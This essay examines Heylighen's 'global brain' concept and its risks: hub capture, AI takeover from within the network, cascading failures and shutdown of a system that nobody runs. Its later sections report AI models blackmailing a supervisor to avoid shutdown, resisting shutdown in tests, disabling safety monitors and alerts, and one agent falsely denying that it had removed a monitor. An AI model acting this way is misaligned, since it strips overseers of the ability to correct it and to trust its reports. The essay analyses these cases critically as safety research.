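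Researchers could infer little about a planetary network even from a clear result. The groups in these experiments had between two and about a thousand members, often copies of a single model, and worked under fixed rules. The global brain would include billions of people who differ from one another, pass laws and change their minds. That variety might stop a common aim from forming, but the network would also have decades in which one could develop. Heylighen's test and MacDermott and colleagues' score both require researchers to see what a system would do under other conditions, and with only one planet, they couldn't repeat the experiment at full size.

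## Whether a network without drives of its own would be safe

Even if the global brain as a whole never develops a drive for power, some of its members will still want power, since they include companies, governments and people with grudges. The network could also do great harm by accident.

### How one member could take over

A network without a controller is hardest to take over when its members deal with one another directly. If 1,000 people all do so, there are 499,500 links (1,000 × 999 ÷ 2), and anyone who gains control of one person controls 999 of them, or 0.2 per cent. If one person instead acts as a go-between for all the others, there are only 999 links, and anyone who gains control of the go-between controls them all.

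Challenge propagation tends to create such hubs. Links grow stronger when they prove useful, so an agent that helps many people acquires strong links to all of them. They bring it more requests, and it becomes more useful by learning from these. The search engine, which Heylighen used to illustrate how the global brain would give advice, is one such hub.

A hub can favour its owner without losing users. Suppose an AI assistant finds builders for a million households a year. The best builder would bring a household 10 units of benefit, and one who works for the assistant's owner would bring 8. Under the learning rule from the example of Ana's apples, a link gains strength whenever the receiver benefits at all, so both builders strengthen the household's link to the assistant equally. If the assistant sends 30 per cent of households to its owner's builders, those households together lose up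 to 600,000 units a year, and no link gets weaker. Links could instead depend on how much each household gained, but few households would know how much another builder would have benefited them. A rival assistant could attract them with better advice, provided they can find that assistant without asking the first one.

A company that only wants money might stop there. A company or person who wants power could use the same position to identify opponents, delay their messages and introduce supporters to one another. The network would keep passing requests along its strongest links, and the hub's owner would decide where they went next.

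A government can order the owner of a hub to obey. Harvard's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, a report on a November 2025 talk by the Microsoft economist E. Glen Weyl, helps explain why this is so effective. Weyl stressed the importance of common knowledge, which people have when they all know something, know that the others know it, and so on. In "The Emperor's New Clothes", everyone can see that the emperor is naked, but they only realise that everyone else sees it too when a child laughs. Weyl said that government censorship in China makes it hard for communities to form around common knowledge. If a hub hides people's complaints from one another, a million people may object to what it does and each believe they are the only one.

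The member that takes over could also be an AI system. Heylighen doesn't expect AI to want power for itself, but he warns that terrorists, criminals or hackers may use it for their own ends. He wants developers to train models to refuse malicious requests and to have experts look for ways around the training, though he admits this doesn't guarantee that nobody else will find one.

### Whether a standalone AI could overtake the network

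In his 2012 paper *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out*, Heylighen argued that a standalone AI would never catch up with the network of people and machines, because the network keeps learning from the world and can also use every advance in AI. This is a reason to think that no AI could take over through its own superior ability.

If the AI counts as part of the network, this prediction can't be wrong, because the network can then do everything the AI can. Suppose people and their other machines can solve 60 out of 100 problems, and a new AI can solve 20 of those 60. Some years later the AI can solve 90, while everyone else can still solve only 60, including 5 that the AI can't. The whole network can now solve 95, which is still 5 more than the AI. But the AI can solve 30 more than everyone else, and that is the comparison that matters if people ever have to oppose it.

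The gap between AI and people has shrunk greatly since 2012, as Anthropic's teams of agents showed with their work on Fermat's Last Theorem and software security. These systems are also no longer cut off from the world, because they can run programs, see the results and try again. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models carried out a self-directed hack of another company, Hugging Face, earlier that year.

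AI agents did worse than humans in the two case studies that Heylighen cites, but models improve from month to month. A better reason for caution is that AI still depends on people for its chips, electricity and buildings.

He would probably answer that AI's progress supports his premise. In his 2026 paper, he attributes the recent jump in AI's abilities to knowledge that billions of people built up over millennia and that models absorbed from the internet. He expects diminishing returns now that models have absorbed most of that knowledge. He argues that they need sensors, microscopes, satellites and people with experience and good hunches to learn more about the world. On this view, today's models are achievements of the global brain and work inside it.

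This is a good account of where the models' abilities came from, but that origin doesn't limit what the models or their owners can do with them, including against the people whose texts supplied them. Billions of people wrote the texts, but a handful of companies hold the strongest models trained on them, so much of the network's knowledge now sits in a few hubs. A model working inside the network also has access to email, code and money, which a sealed program wouldn't have. Heylighen's answer therefore suggests that an AI is less likely to defeat the network from outside, but it doesn't show that one couldn't take control from within.

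Nor does a takeover require more ability than everyone else combined. No dictator has ever known more than the whole population he ruled.

### What AI agents have done

If AI systems are to work throughout the network, it matters whether people can supervise them and switch them off. Thorstad (2026) discusses several tests of this in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. In one, Claude 4 could infer from fictional emails that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

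Heylighen's paper describes a very similar hypothetical case. An AI wants to help a user who is about to lose his job, so it looks for incriminating information to blackmail the user's boss. Heylighen thinks training can prevent such obvious wrongs. But he thereby accepts that a helpful system might do something harmful as a means to an end, even though it has absorbed the values of the people who wrote its training texts.

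In another test, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next one would shut them down. The three most capable models avoided shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. When the researchers told them to allow it, the rate fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 per cent when it was told to put allowing shutdown above everything else. A team at Google DeepMind then eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply.

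Thorstad warns against inferring too much from this. The models could do no serious harm in the test, which used a single task, and most of the problems that remained after clearer instructions came from one model out of 13. He is right that the test is far from showing that AI would resist shutdown during a catastrophe. But people who need to stop a system quickly may not have time to find instructions that work.

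The models in these tests date from 2025, and more recent ones have weakened supervision in real work. ABC News describes two cases that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026. In the first, an agent working on a repair switched off automatic alerts to the company's security team. It had been told earlier not to send messages while it searched the workplace chat, and took this as a reason to stop the alerts too. In the second, an agent moving a program removed the program's monitor to match another version, then told the user that it hadn't. Both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) adds that OpenAI had seen agents launch software with the monitoring off in several other cases.

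OpenAI said this could be "benign" over-persistence, which roughly means that an agent sticks too stubbornly to its task. But it also said it had no satisfying explanation yet and had not determined whether the agents were following instructions too zealously or tended to evade monitoring.

Over-persistence would fit Heylighen's view that AI has no drives of its own. The first agent may have had no interest in escaping supervision, just as a cleaner might unplug a smoke alarm only to use the vacuum cleaner. But the security team still stopped getting alerts. So even if Heylighen is right about why AI systems act as they do, he can't infer that they won't interfere with the means of controlling them.

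The false denial is harder to explain this way. The agent may have issued the denial so that the user would accept its work, or it may have been wrong about what it had done. Heylighen notes that language models seem to make up plausible explanations of their own thinking, as people often do. But reporting whether a program still has its monitor is simpler than explaining one's thinking. Researchers could learn more by giving agents tasks that the monitor never obstructs, since a merely over-persistent agent would then have no reason to touch it. OpenAI says it is developing tests for a tendency to evade monitoring.

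OpenAI reports that its model GPT-6 Astra respects security boundaries better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. But The Korea Times reports that the agent that removed the monitor and denied it was running on Astra. And if a company switches to a model that misbehaves half as often per task but gives it three times as many tasks, incidents will rise by 50%.

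In a global brain, how often agents switch off their monitoring may matter more than why. If agents in thousands of companies occasionally do so to finish a job, and nobody notices, supervision will decline across the network even if no person or machine is trying to escape it.

### Harm without a drive

Heylighen also expects a global brain to be dangerous in ways that have nothing to do with ambition. The abstract of *Return to Eden?* on the P2P Foundation Wiki lists four main dangers on the way to his utopia:

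- cascading failures, which many close connections make easier
- "psychological parasites" that make people lose touch with reality
- the loss of human abilities through an unnatural, passive lifestyle
- a conservative backlash against changes that come too fast

A cascading failure is one that causes further failures. Suppose five data centres can each handle 100 units of work, and each is handling 80. If one breaks down, the other four take over its work and handle 100 units each, which is just within their limits. But if each had been handling 85 units, the other four would have to handle 106.25 units each, and they would all fail too. With n centres that each carry a load L and can handle at most C, the rest survive the loss of one only if:

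L × n ÷ (n − 1) ≤ C

In this example, an increase of about 6 per cent in everyone's work turns a harmless breakdown into a total one. Because of this kind of non-linearity, Heylighen says that nobody can predict the precise impact of these dangers. Connections make large failures worse, but they also make small ones rarer, because without them every breakdown would leave one fifth of the users without service.

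Psychological parasites spread through people and harm them. A rumour that frightens people into warning their friends can spread very fast, whether or not it is true or does them any good. The chatbots that have encouraged some users' paranoid thoughts may be a related problem, though these users don't necessarily pass their delusions on. In 2026 Heylighen added that AI agents could become parasites too. If they could copy themselves with variations, those that produced the most copies would become the most common. Such an agent would be much like a computer virus with the intelligence to adapt, and it could begin to spread without any desire to do so.

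People who let the network do their work may forget how to do it themselves. This loss of skill makes cascading failures worse, because a hospital whose nurses haven't worked out a dose by hand for 20 years will suffer far more from a breakdown than one whose nurses still practise. It also weakens Heylighen's old assurance that people could stop using the network, since they would still be free to stop but patients might die if they did.

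Unlike the other dangers, the backlash might be a response to real harm. ABC News links to a poll in which most Americans called AI bad for society and opposed more data centres. Heylighen sees such opposition as a danger if it stops the network from solving people's problems, but people who think the network is making their lives worse can use it to correct the network. A sudden backlash could still do harm, for instance by shutting down systems that hospitals depend on. But a network that treated all opposition as a disturbance would lose one of the best signs that something was wrong.

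On his page at the Global Brain Institute, Heylighen calls his scenario "fundamentally optimistic" despite these dangers. In the abstract, he writes that precautions, including the global immune system, may prevent the greatest risks and "thus secure" the return to Eden. This is hard to reconcile with his statement that nobody can predict how the disturbances will turn out. Precautions can still help, as spare capacity does in the data centres, but people would have to choose them without knowing which dangers are the greatest.

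### Correcting a system that nobody runs

A company can withdraw or update its own faulty product, but correcting a mistake in a network may require many organisations to act. Suppose a data broker wrongly records that a tenant hasn't paid her rent, and ten companies copy the mistake. If each has a 90 per cent chance of correcting its copy when she complains, and they decide independently, the chance that all ten will is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. If just one doesn't, its software may send the mistake back to the other nine, and each company can truthfully say that it got the information from somebody else.

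Lina knows what the mistake is, but Schneider worries about combinations of AI services too opaque for people to understand, where there may be no obvious mistake to report.

Switching off the whole network would be harder still. Thorstad describes the usual shutdown problem as designing agents that shut down on request, don't try to prevent such requests, and otherwise do their jobs well. This assumes there is an agent to receive the request, but nobody can send one to the global brain as a whole. People would have to switch off its parts, and a hospital, a power company and an army might each have a good reason to stay connected. So the network could keep running even with no drive to survive, because each operator would want the others to disconnect first.

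Thorstad also quotes an older, broader list of requirements for agents by Nate Soares and colleagues, which includes a tendency to repair broken safety measures. A network of perfectly obedient machines might fail this requirement too. If an agent removes a monitor and nobody has the job of putting it back, the monitor will stay off.

People would still have some control over parts of the network. A government can close a data centre or fine a company, and engineers can isolate a group of computers that is causing trouble. These measures work well when the harm comes from one place, but less well when it comes from how the parts respond to one another, as in Lina's case.

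### What dispersed control prevents

Having no one in charge is also the global brain's best safety feature. As Omohundro pointed out, mistakes in the design of a single ruling system might quickly become irreversible. In a network, a member with a bad goal has to deal with others who don't share it.

Suppose any controller has a 5 per cent chance of ending up with a disastrous goal. The chance of a disaster then depends on how control is arranged and what kind of harm we have in mind:

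| Arrangement | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| One controller decides everything | 5% |
| Ten independent controllers, and at least six must have the bad goal | about 0.0003% |
| Ten independent controllers, and any one can cause the disaster alone | about 40% |
| Ten copies of one system, which all have the bad goal or all lack it | 5% |

These figures are invented, but they show what the argument for dispersed control depends on. The argument is extremely strong for harm that needs many members to cooperate, such as disarming every police force. It fails for harm that one member can do alone, such as releasing a deadly virus, because adding members makes it more likely that one of them will do it. Dispersing control also adds no protection if the members are so alike that they all go wrong together. Control of a global brain in which billions of people rely on copies of a few models may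 therefore be much less dispersed than it looks.

Weyl gives a different reason to prefer a network that includes people. In his view, superintelligence has existed for thousands of years, because corporations, democracies, religions and cultures all have capabilities that no individual has. He argues that separating digital systems from people makes them dangerous, because they lose the feedback they need to maintain homeostasis, the stable internal conditions of a living body. He says it also makes them less useful, and gives the example of Japanese factories after the Second World War, where workers who received well-chosen information about the whole production process became better at improving their own part of it.

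This fits the OpenAI cases well. The alerts to the security team were feedback from a machine to people who could correct it, and the situation became more dangerous when the agent cut them off. It also gives us a reason to worry about building a superintelligence that would need no help from anyone.

But including people isn't enough if they give the wrong feedback. The patients with back pain in the earlier example were part of the network, and it learned from their clicks to show them more alarming videos. Weyl has a similar concern about social media. According to Harvard, he thinks it has made Western societies more polarised by favouring divisive voices. One remedy he pointed to is Polis, a tool used by Taiwan's government that shows people how posts fit into different clusters of opinion and what seemingly opposed ideas have in common. Somebody has to choose what such a tool displays,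 just as somebody in the factory had to choose which information the workers would find useful.

Weyl's argument also doesn't require the network to lack goals. The corporations and democracies on his list have many goals, and some of the corporations want much more power. He values a system's ability to adapt when something goes wrong, and people can help it adapt only if they learn of the problem in time and can still change what the system does.
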